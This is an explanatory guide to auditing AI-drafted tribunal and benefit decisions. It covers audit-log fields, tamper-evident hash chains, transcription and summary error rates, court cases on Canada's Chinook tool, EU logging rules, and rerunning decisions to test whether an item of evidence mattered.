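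When the facts were complete, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. When facts were missing, they correctly declined to decide in only 15% of those cases on average, ranging from 8% for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30% for GPT 5.2. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

The prompt partly explains this, because it included a request for a "clear determination" but no statement that the system could decline to give one. But a careless agency might write a similar prompt, so the result is still a useful warning.

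Afane and colleagues then told the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. GPT 5.2 rose from 30% to 90% on the incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on the complete ones, because it refused to decide some cases that had enough facts. The paper presents this as a general trade-off, but its results only partly support that. Gemini 3 lost two points on complete cases while rising from 15% to 65% on incomplete ones, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, though it still recognised only 44% of the gaps.

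The researchers got the best results by making the software fill in an evidence checklist before it could decide. The first step lists what the law requires for that type of claim. The second looks for a fact that meets each requirement and quotes the passage, or marks the requirement as unaddressed. The last reviews these findings and either allows a decision or lists the missing facts. Running on Sonnet 4.5, this method scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the checking and review steps, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70%, so the separate review seems to matter.

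The 89% figure may not hold in a working tribunal. The same team wrote the questions and designed the method, and its incomplete cases were simply missing a fact. Real files contain vague statements and witnesses who contradict each other, as the researchers acknowledge. Newer models may also behave differently. An auditor can still use the checklist without trusting the software that fills it in. She lists what the law requires in a case, enters the evidence that bears on each requirement, and examines any requirements left without evidence.

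Finding that evidence is missing is useful only if someone then asks a good question about it. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that suggests follow-up questions to Colorado's adjudicators and tested it in a randomised trial on real past claims. The adjudicators liked the tool, but they worked no better or faster with it than colleagues did without it.

The auditor should also count how often an automated tribunal requests more evidence. In a study of unemployment insurance that Afane and colleagues cite, human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. Appeals should need fewer requests because they come later and usually include a hearing. But if the software has drafted 10,000 decisions and never requested a missing document, the auditor should pull some of the thinnest files and check what evidence was missing when it decided them.

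## What the audit log must record and how to check it

An evidence inventory lists what the software should have received in a case. An auditor needs the audit log to find out what happened to each item. This log is the time-stamped record of what the system received, did and produced, and of what people did with its output. Engineers usually design logs to explain why a program crashed or slowed down. Such a log might show that a drafting job took 94 seconds and finished without an error, but not what happened to a claimant's missing discharge note. An audit log should have much more detail, enough for an outsider to reconstruct a single decision.

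### What to record

The right-hand column of this table shows which of the five claims about an item of evidence each field helps to test.

| Field | What the log should hold | Claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | A hash for each item in the case file, and another for each item the drafting software received | The item was available; it reached the system |
| Extracted text | The text itself, with page and character counts | The system processed it |
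| Retrieval results | The query, the passages that went to the model, and the passages that the search dropped | The system processed it |
| Prompts | Everything the model received, including standing instructions and summaries | The system processed it; it could affect the result |
| Versions and settings | The exact version of the model, the other programs and the legal database, with all settings | It could affect the result |
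| Output | Every draft, including the rejected ones | The reasons deal with it |
| Human edits | Each change to the draft, and who made it | The reasons deal with it |
| Documents opened | Which items the referee opened, and for how long | The referee received and examined it herself |
| Times | A time for each event above | The item was available before the decision |

An auditor who could have only one of these fields should choose the prompts, because they contain all the case material the model had. If the discharge note isn't in them, the model didn't have it, even if the draft mentions it. The prompts also contain the operator's instructions, so the auditor can see whether those fixed the outcome in advance. If the model takes images directly, the log should hold each image exactly as the model received it, because the tribunal's software may have shrunk it until the handwriting was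 illegible.

The version field should give the exact release, because vendors can update a model without changing its product name. An auditor needs the version and settings to repeat a decision, but she may not get the same text twice, so the log must also keep the original draft. It should keep rejected drafts too. If a referee asked for five drafts before she got the result she wanted, an auditor couldn't tell from a log that kept only the last one.

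### Showing that nobody changed the log

A tribunal that faces a complaint has a motive to alter its records, so the auditor needs a way to detect changes. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

Here is a chain of four entries with invented four-character codes. Real codes are much longer (64 characters with SHA-256, a common method). The last column shows the codes after someone changes entry 2 to record that the text-recognition program found 1,240 characters in the photograph.

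| Entry | Event | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, software receives the photograph | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:01, text recognition returns 0 characters | b940 | 2fd8 |
| 3 | 09:03, model drafts a denial | 05ae | e613 |
| 4 | 09:15, referee signs | d27b | 91c4 |

Entry 1 keeps its code because nothing before it changed. Entry 2 gets a new code because its text is different. Entries 3 and 4 have the same text as before, but their codes also change because each depends on the code above it. An auditor who recomputes the chain and compares the last code with the original d27b will know that somebody altered the log.

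But whoever can edit the entries can usually recompute the codes too, and the new chain will be consistent. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the last code kept somewhere the tribunal can't alter it. The tribunal can deposit the code every day with an outside body, such as a national archive or another court, or publish it. A company called Surety has printed such codes in the *New York Times* since the 1990s for this purpose. A deposit doesn't protect entries that were altered before it was made, so the tribunal should make one before it issues the decision, when nobody has complained yet.

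To check one item against a chain, a claimant would have to recompute every later entry, which is awkward and would require the tribunal to show her other people's entries. A Merkle tree solves this. The software hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single top hash remains. The hypothetical tribunal hears 10,000 cases a year with 40 items each, so it starts with 400,000 hashes. The first round of pairing leaves 200,000, the second leaves 100,000, and the nineteenth leaves one.

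To prove that the photograph of the discharge note is in the tree, the tribunal gives the worker 19 hashes, one for each round. She hashes her own copy of the photograph, joins the result to the first of the 19 in the order given, and hashes the pair. She repeats this with each remaining hash, using the latest result each time. If the final result matches the top hash that the outside body holds, her photograph is one of the 400,000 items. The proof takes up about 600 bytes and doesn't show her anyone else's documents.

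Her check may fail even if nobody has done anything wrong, because email and messaging programs often compress photographs, and even slight compression completely changes the hash. The tribunal should therefore send her a copy of the file it received and a receipt with that file's hash. A tree of everything in the case file proves only that the note was available. To prove that the note reached the drafting software, the tribunal needs a tree of what that software received.

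### What an unaltered log can leave out

A hash chain protects the entries in a log, but it doesn't ensure that the log is true or complete. If a program writes "file loaded" before it tries to load the file, and the attempt fails, the chain will preserve a false entry. If a referee pastes a witness statement into a chatbot on her own phone, the log will have no entry for it. The Sardinian judge's judgment still contained the chatbot's opening words, but a court's case-management log would probably have had no record of the chatbot.

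The auditor can look for omissions by comparing the log with records kept by others. Companies that host language models usually charge by the amount of text processed. If the vendor's bill covers 31,000 requests and the log has 30,000, a thousand are unaccounted for. Every decision the tribunal issued should also have a log, and the entries in each log should be numbered consecutively. To find false entries, the auditor can take a random sample of items, hash the original files, extract the text again and compare the results with the log. She can also put a test document through a dummy case and check which steps the log records. None of these checks will reveal whether a referee used a chatbot on a phone, which she may find out only by asking staff or examining their devices.

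Even a complete and accurate log can't show that an item of evidence mattered, but it lets the auditor test this by rerunning the decision with the same software, settings and file.

### Proof without disclosure

An agency may be willing to prove that it followed a fixed procedure but not to publish the procedure or the case files. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed using two cryptographic tools to prove this without publishing either.

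The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before it decides any cases, the agency hashes its decision program together with a long random number and publishes the hash. If it later shows an auditor the program and the random number, she can recompute the hash and confirm that the agency didn't switch programs in between. The random number prevents guessing. If the agency committed to a medical form the same way but left out the random number, someone who knew the form had only a few possible answers could hash each version and see which one matched.

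The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The agency commits to its program and to the claimant's data, then publishes a proof that running this program on this data produced this decision. The claimant can check that the agency applied the same program to her as to everyone else, without seeing the program or anyone else's data.

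This kind of proof works well for a formula that ranks applications or selects tax returns for inspection. It is far harder to produce for a language model, which performs billions of multiplications for every word or word fragment it writes, because the proof has to cover all of them. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The proof took just under 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Proof systems have probably become faster since then, but the largest models are much bigger than that one, and the work grows with the length of the text. These systems also generally require a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose output can differ slightly from the original's. A tribunal that rents its model from a vendor can't make the proof unless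 the vendor cooperates.

The proof also doesn't show that the case file was complete. If text recognition returned no text for the discharge note, the agency would commit to an empty page, and a proof that the model processed that page correctly would still be valid. For most tribunals, it makes more sense to let an auditor under a duty of confidentiality open the commitments and repeat the work. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the trouble mainly where no outsider may see the files.

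### Chinook, and notes deleted every day

Canadian courts have reviewed decisions made with a tool whose working material the government deletes. Since 2018, visa officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) have used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays applicants' details from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet. Mach reports in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (2026) that most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021, from an affidavit in a case brought by Abigail Ocran. IRCC had refused her a study permit, and she argued that its reasons were contradictory, peculiar and even inhuman. She lost in February 2022, and the court did not rule on whether the record was complete.

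IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) describes Chinook as a display tool that uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The department maintains that officers still review everything an applicant submits. According to Mach, the tool reduced pages of documents to a few lines, and officers were making decisions without a complete review. A record of which documents each officer opened, and for how long, would do much to settle whether officers review the full application.

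The Federal Court considered the problem of missing records in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run a production business. An officer refused her a permit, partly on the ground that the studies made no sense for her career. The file contained a note that the officer had used Chinook. Mehrara's lawyers argued that the court's record was incomplete without the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and any "risk indicators" (warnings about patterns of concern among applicants). They hadn't filed a motion to obtain this material because the department deletes it daily. They also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence.

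Justice Michael Battista rejected both arguments. He treated the working notes as a record of an officer's passing thoughts, which matter little once she has given her reasons. Mehrara's file had no flagged risk indicators, and everything in the spreadsheet except the notes was also in the main system. Mehrara's lawyers had estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the application, but the judge dismissed the estimate as untested assumptions. Logged times could have provided a measurement of how long the officer spent.

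Battista set the refusal aside anyway, because the officer's reasons did not answer Mehrara's detailed explanation of why she wanted the degree. In his view, a claimant doesn't need the decision-maker's whole file to prove that evidence was ignored, because the reasons will show it. That is much less likely to hold for a language model, which can write about a document from its title alone.

He limited the ruling to the error and the evidence before him, and warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present. Other Chinook cases have had similar results. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two from 2023, *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, in which general objections to the tool failed because nobody had linked it to a particular error. In *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, also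 from 2023, the court criticised reasons that were illogical or did not address the applicant's explanation.

Claimants must link the tool to an error, which is hard when the evidence of the link is gone. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this kind of problem a "Catch-22" because claimants need information to justify a request for information. They object that Mehrara could not investigate whether a shortened view of her evidence had influenced the officer. The criticism is fair, because the data that survives in the main system shows what the officer could have looked at, but not what was on the officer's screen at the time of the decision.

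Battista distinguished all this from cases in which nobody could tell whether a document had reached the decision-maker. Courts have overturned decisions for that reason. In a case brought by a Ms Kaur, the Federal Court found a refusal of permanent residence unfair because the officer had relied on a record that was incomplete through no fault of Ms Kaur's. A Canadian claimant therefore has a much stronger case if she can show that a document went missing than if she can show only that notes did. For an automated tribunal, then, the file hashes and the list of what the software received are the most useful fields in court.

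### Europe's logging rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists in Annex III. The list covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It also covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, which would include many benefit agencies' systems. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. A company that sells summarising software might try to claim this exemption, but it would be hard to claim for a tool that drafts the decision.

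The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article does not list reconstructing the decision in an individual case as a purpose, so a log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 without showing which exhibits the model received.

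These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for systems on the Annex III list is 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the change. Systems already in use by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So a court could use an unchanged drafting tool for years before having to comply, and a private arbitration body might never have to comply for a tool it already had.

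Once the rules apply, the European Union's *Article 19* requires the company that provides the system to keep any logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the "deployer", here the tribunal. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change them. Because each duty covers only logs "under their control", the prompts could go unkept if the tribunal and the provider each assume that the other is keeping them, so their contract should specify which records each must keep.

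Six months can be too short. Mehrara's court case has a 2023 docket number and was heard on 29 August 2024, at least seven months after it was filed, so a log kept for six months from the refusal would have been deleted before the hearing. Six months of logs would also have covered only a fraction of the cases affected by the British case-management fault. A tribunal has a good argument that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should last until nobody can appeal or reopen the case. The simplest rule is to keep the log for as long as the case file.

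Technical standards may eventually specify more of what to log. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. iTeh Standards' listing, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives the European version's publication date as 14 June 2027, which would be less than six months before the AI Act's duties begin. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a document on common logging capabilities for AI systems in general, so a tribunal will probably still have to decide for itself to log dropped passages and the referee's edits.

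### Privacy and the secrecy of deliberation

Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything. A full log of 10,000 appeals would contain medical records and wage slips three or four times: as files, as extracted text, in prompts and perhaps in drafts. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft or leaks. IRCC defends Chinook's lack of storage on these grounds, calling it "a privacy-centric approach" that avoids a new database of personal information.

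A tribunal should avoid needless copies, but that doesn't justify deleting the only record of what an officer or a program worked from. The tribunal can keep the documents in the case file and put only commitments in the hash chain. If the software used a document unchanged, the log can point to it instead of copying it. When the law requires the tribunal to delete the file, it can delete the documents and the random numbers used in their commitments, and leave the chain intact. An auditor can then no longer repeat the decision, but most privacy laws would probably accept that loss.

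Privacy is also a weak reason to refuse a claimant the log of her own case, since much of the information is about her, but it is a stronger reason when the log covers other people. Cen and colleagues describe how OpenAI cited its users' privacy when the *New York Times* sought records of ChatGPT's output in a copyright case, although it had used such data for training. A court had ordered it to keep the records, even of chats that users had deleted. An audit of a whole tribunal raises the same concern, because it covers people who didn't ask for it. Random samples and a duty of confidentiality reduce the intrusion but don't remove it.

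The secrecy of deliberation protects the freedom of judges and officials to try out ideas before they decide. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* connects *Mehrara* to this principle, and concludes that people who want to know how governments use such tools should turn to freedom-of-information requests and new legislation instead of judicial review. Battista thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every note an official made while reaching a decision.

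Most of the fields in the table, including the model's rejected drafts, record only what machines did. The sensitive fields record the referee's own prompts, her edits, and the documents she opened. Logging these amounts to surveillance of her work, and she may respond by opening every exhibit and leaving it on the screen without reading it.

The tribunal could keep those three fields under seal and release them only for a specific reason, such as evidence that a referee signed without looking at the file. It could still publish summary statistics, including the share of drafts that referees altered and the median time they spent on a case. The alternative is to let each official choose what to preserve. According to openparliament.ca, IRCC official Pemi Gill told members of parliament that anything pertinent to a decision goes into the main system, although officers may jot something down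 on paper. Under that arrangement, an officer whose decision is in question also decides which of her notes were pertinent.

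## Comparing recordings with transcripts and summaries

A reliable log can prove which transcript the model received, but not that the transcript is accurate. Software that drafts decisions usually works from text, as Nevada's tool does from hearing transcripts. If the warehouse worker said "I did call" and the transcript reads "I didn't call", every later step can work correctly and still rely on something she never said. The people in the room may remember her words for a while, but months later the recording is the only reliable check.

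More tribunals will soon depend on automated transcripts. The UK judiciary is testing automated transcription in courts and tribunals, and some immigration judges use it for their notes, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

### How to check a transcript

The auditor starts by confirming that the recording is complete, comparing its length with the start and end times in the log and with the referee's notes of any breaks. If a hearing lasted 70 minutes and the recording lasts 52, somebody has to explain the difference. Long hearings often produce a new file after each break, and the last file is easy to lose. If no recording exists, she should report that nobody can check the transcript, rather than accept it by default.

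She then lines up the recording and the transcript by time. Most speech-recognition programs attach a time to each word or phrase, so a program can search every hearing for speech missing from the transcript and for words transcribed when nobody was speaking. At 150 words a minute, a 40-second gap means about 100 missing words. She should take the transcript from the logged prompt, because the copy in the case file may contain corrections made after the model drafted the decision.

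Listening to everything would take as long as the hearings did, so the auditor listens to one-minute passages drawn at random, each from a different hearing. These give an error rate for the whole tribunal. To find out whether a particular decision rests on a misheard word, she also listens to the passages about disputed facts, such as each mention of the worker's phone call. She must leave these passages out of the error rate because she didn't choose them at random.

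Two people transcribe each passage separately without seeing the machine's transcript, because someone who has read it first is likely to hear the same words, especially on a bad phone line. The transcribers should write "inaudible" where they can't make out the words. If the machine has produced a fluent sentence at that point, the auditor should treat it as unreliable.

Finally, someone who knows what the parties disputed, but not who won, sorts the errors by whether they could have changed the outcome. Counting wrong words is a poor substitute, as these invented examples from the worker's hearing show.

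| What the person said | What the transcript has | Words wrong | Could it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um, so, I, I was, you know, in the hospital" | "I was in the hospital" | 5 of 10 | No |
| "I did call the supervisor that morning" | "I didn't call the supervisor that morning" | 1 of 7 | Yes, if the employer says she gave no notice |
| "They let me out at nine" | "They let me out at five" | 1 of 6 | Yes, because her shift began at 2 p.m. |
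| Supervisor: "Nobody called me" | Worker: "Nobody called me" | 0 of 3 | Yes, because it reads as her own admission |

Recordings with poor sound should make up a larger share of the sample. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), software made 7.3 errors per 100 words on clips with poor sound, compared with 4.65 on the rest. Error rates may be higher for hearings, because most witnesses speak less clearly than radio presenters.

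Oversampling needs a correction afterwards. Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical tribunal's hearing time has poor sound. The auditor draws 150 passages from that fifth and 150 from the rest. Nine of the poor passages (6%) and three of the others (2%) contain an error that could change an outcome. Simply adding them together gives 12 in 300, or 4%, which is too high because half the sample came from a fifth of the audio. She should weight each rate by its share of the hearing time:

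(0.2 × 6%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 2.8%

At that rate, an hour-long hearing has 1.7 such passages on average. The estimate is based on only twelve errors, so the true rate could be between about 1% and 5%.

### How often speech recognition is wrong

Vendors and researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports the errors in a police body-camera recording with background noise and people talking over each other. In a passage of 484 words, the software replaced 84, dropped 46 and added 27, for an error rate of 157 ÷ 484, or 32%. That is one short recording in harsh conditions, and most hearing rooms are quieter. Together with the radio figures, it shows that a tribunal can learn little about transcription accuracy in its own hearings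 from a vendor's single accuracy number.

Transcription error rates also differ between groups of speakers. The best-known study, by Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, is now dated, but it shows why auditors check for this. According to the extract in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), it tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in wording or grammar didn't cause it.

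*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives more recent word error rates for speakers in the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington state.

| System | African American | Caucasian American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
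| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

On average, the Caucasian American speakers had the lowest error rate. But Amazon's system made fewer errors for every group than any of the other three systems made for Caucasian Americans, and IBM's had no gap between African American and Caucasian American speakers. A tribunal can therefore reduce errors for everyone by choosing a better system, although a gap may remain. It can't assume that a published gap applies to its own software, so the auditor should measure errors separately for each group that appears before the tribunal.

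Transcription software can have a low word error rate and still get dates and case numbers wrong. In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings full of identifiers, commands and other terms that have to be exact. Even the best system got at least one critical value wrong in 31% of the recordings. A system's word error rate correlated only weakly with its score on exact values (−0.28, where −1 would mean that the system with fewer word errors always did better). Witnesses rarely mention computer commands, so a tribunal's failure rate should be lower than 31%, but the auditor should still check every date, time, sum and number in the sampled passages separately.

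#### Words that nobody spoke

Speech-recognition software can also write fluent sentences that nobody said. Much of the research concerns Whisper, OpenAI's family of models. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a 2024 study found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions, and more in recordings with long pauses.

Speech recognition systems still invent text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a test on 4,421 clips without speech. Every OpenAI model tested produced words for every clip, while Malaysian-turbo-v3 did so for 8.5%. On difficult recordings of speech, *HALAS* (2026) found invented text in 21% to 44% of utterances, depending on the system. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports rates of up to 20% on noisy conversations, but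 consistently low rates on a cleaner set of recordings.

None of these figures is for tribunal hearings, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts for one. They do suggest listening to the long silences in a hearing, such as when a witness reads an exhibit or the referee writes a note. The time alignment will show any words the software wrote during those silences.

If an operator filters out the stock phrases that the software often produces, the filter could also delete something a witness really said. In the test on silent clips, 54% of the output from one Whisper model consisted exactly of such phrases, but they also appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts of clips with speech. It is safer to run a speech detector first and send only the speech to the model, although a detector that is too strict will discard quiet answers. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error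 Rate*, traced one model's 32% error figure to the speech detector they had placed in front of it. When they relaxed the detector, the figure fell to 6%. The auditor should therefore find out what the detector removed.

### Interpreters, overlapping voices and gestures

In an interpreted hearing, the English transcript contains the interpreter's words. If the witness says "they threatened me" and the interpreter says "they shouted at me", the transcript can match the English audio and still misstate the evidence. The auditor needs someone who speaks both languages to transcribe the original answer and compare it with the interpretation.

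The transcript may not show that there was an original answer. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and ran them through several systems. With only English selected, three systems lost the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, those three still lost it in 33% to 46%, while three other systems lost it in at most 20%. Joined clips are a rough model of an interpreted hearing, but the language setting is easy to check and can matter a great deal for a witness who answers partly in English.

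Interpreting errors can start before any software is involved. The UN's refugee agency audited British asylum interviews and published its findings in March 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office fully accepted seven of the agency's ten recommendations but only partly accepted the one on interpreter training.

Overlapping speech is much easier to sort out if each person has a separate microphone and audio track. If the tribunal has only one mixed track, the auditor should listen to interruptions in full and check who said what, because attributing a statement to the wrong person can do more harm than getting a word wrong.

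Text also omits gestures and tone. A witness may nod, point to a spot on a plan, or say "oh, sure, he was very helpful" with obvious sarcasm. The referee can get some of this into the transcript by describing gestures aloud. For the rest, the auditor needs video, and she should look mainly for gestures that answered a question. I wouldn't want software or a referee to rely much on a witness's nervousness, since people are poor at judging from someone's manner whether they are lying.

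### The Home Office's asylum summaries

A summary can be bad even if the transcript is correct. In 2024, the UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decision-makers with and without the tool. The pilot had two eight-week phases. In one, 60 people used the tool and 15 were in the comparison group; in the other, the numbers were 45 and 15. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

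People with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72, though participants reported these data themselves. Technical specialists read every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so a decision-maker who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search for its source. Only 26 people answered the survey after the pilot, and 23% of them, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries.

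The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Its reviewers had checked a sample from each group and found similar proportions of sound decisions. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the comparison couldn't show how those would have affected decisions.

The pilot was also so small that the reviewers could have missed a large effect even if they had checked all 429 decisions, and the evaluation doesn't give the number they checked. The National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025, according to ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*. If the comparison group had that error rate, the rate with the tool would have had to be about 58% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One extra bad decision in every hundred would be a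 serious harm in asylum cases, but the Home Office would need about 38,000 cases in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

Comparing each summary directly with its transcript is far more efficient. A few hundred comparisons can show how often a summary leaves out a material fact, though they don't measure the effect on decisions.

The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) added that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the tool saves 23 minutes only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because reading the summary first can also help people read the transcript faster. A log of the transcript pages people open would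 settle whether the saving comes from skipping the transcript.

Home Office specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Illingworth, drawing on official disclosures, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, but doesn't explain the other 19. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed. A summary fails if the specialists find it unhelpful as an introduction to the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't make it fail. So the 22% doesn't fully count omissions, the fault a decision-maker is least likely to notice. It also isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because specialists in the pilot removed summaries for missing information.

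Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. This is a weak objection to the measured failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries they checked at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%, however many summaries there were. The 0.3% may also be too low, because it assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, while ECRE counts about 100,000 asylum applicants in the whole of 2025. The objection is much stronger as a concern about protection from faulty summaries. Specialists stopped these before anyone used them in the pilot, but now nearly all summaries reach decision-makers without that check.

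The Home Office also has an inbox where caseworkers can report problems. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months, far fewer than the 45 failures specialists found in 203 summaries. Evidently, most caseworkers either don't notice the failures or don't report them.

Asylum claimants could notice some of the errors in the summaries of their interviews if they saw them. Illingworth notes that claimants can correct the interview record but can't see the summary. According to Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), nobody tells claimants that the Home Office is using AI, and caseworkers don't have to check its output against the source. The borders inspectorate is considering an inspection, and the Home Office has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

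### Summaries that the parties check

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) shows its summaries to the parties. Its AI arbitrator became available in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it. These cases have no live witnesses, so there is no hearing to record, and the summary covers the parties' written claims and exhibits.

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes a process in which the parties upload their submissions and the software writes a case summary. The parties check the summary and send comments. A human arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews and may rewrite before issuing it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* confirms that the parties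 never see the draft.

The parties' check suits this kind of case. A builder claiming $40,000 for extra work will notice if the summary omits the claim, probably sooner than an arbitrator who has just opened the file. The check also comes early enough for a correction to affect the draft. And because nobody has won yet, the AAA can't dismiss an objection as a complaint about losing.

It would work less well in a benefit appeal. Suppose the warehouse worker's summary mentions her hospital stay but omits the time of her discharge. She doesn't know that the case depends on that time, so she approves the summary. A lawyer would probably ask for it to be added, but many benefit appellants don't have one.

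A tribunal can make omissions easier to spot by asking each party to list the facts that matter most to them before they see the summary, so that someone can compare the two. Each sentence in the summary should also link to its source; the Home Office's pilot version did not include these links. These steps won't help a party who doesn't know which facts matter in law, so unrepresented people still need someone to explain the issues.

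Parties also have no reason to correct mistakes in their own favour. If the software turns a builder's claim of "about six weeks' delay, partly our fault" into "six weeks' delay", the builder may approve it. Each side should therefore see the summary of the other side's case as well as its own.

A party's approval of a summary doesn't show how the software used it afterwards. The software might draft from an earlier version without the party's corrections, or have the corrected version and give it no weight. The auditor can check for the first problem by comparing the approved text with the text in the drafting prompt. She should also read the parties' comments and check which ones the tribunal accepted. If nobody ever asks for a correction, the summaries may be excellent, or the parties may be clicking "approve" without reading them.

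The human arbitrator could catch what the parties miss, but Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator must review the submissions. The lack of guidance will matter more as the scheme grows. The law firm Dechert reported in April 2026 that the AAA planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later in the year.

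## Testing whether an item of evidence affected the decision

An accurate transcript or summary can reach the model and still make no difference to the decision. To find out whether an item could have changed the result, the auditor repeats the decision with that item removed or altered. This doesn't work properly with a human referee, who remembers the case after deciding it, but software can start fresh each time. The auditor can therefore give it the same file hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time.

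These tests cover only the software's draft. If the referee read the file and rewrote the draft, the tests don't show how she assessed the evidence.

### Repeating the decision with nothing changed

The auditor first reruns the unchanged file several times. Otherwise, if the result changes when she removes a letter, she can't tell whether the removal caused the change or it would have happened anyway.

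She has to keep everything that goes into the draft fixed: the model and its settings, the standing instructions, the legal database, the search index, the extracted text and the order of the documents. The version records in the audit log should give her most of this. The date and the cache are easy to forget. If the system puts today's date in the prompt, the model may treat an appeal filed on time a year ago as late. A cache returns a stored answer when the same request comes in again, so 20 reruns may be one answer copied 20 times.

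A tribunal that rents its model may not be able to keep using the same version. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI models as judges, but Google withdrew one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, before their follow-up experiment. They switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and reran the original prompts on it to keep the comparison fair. If a tribunal's model has been withdrawn, an auditor should likewise rerun the original prompts on the replacement, and should report that it is newer than the model that decided the case.

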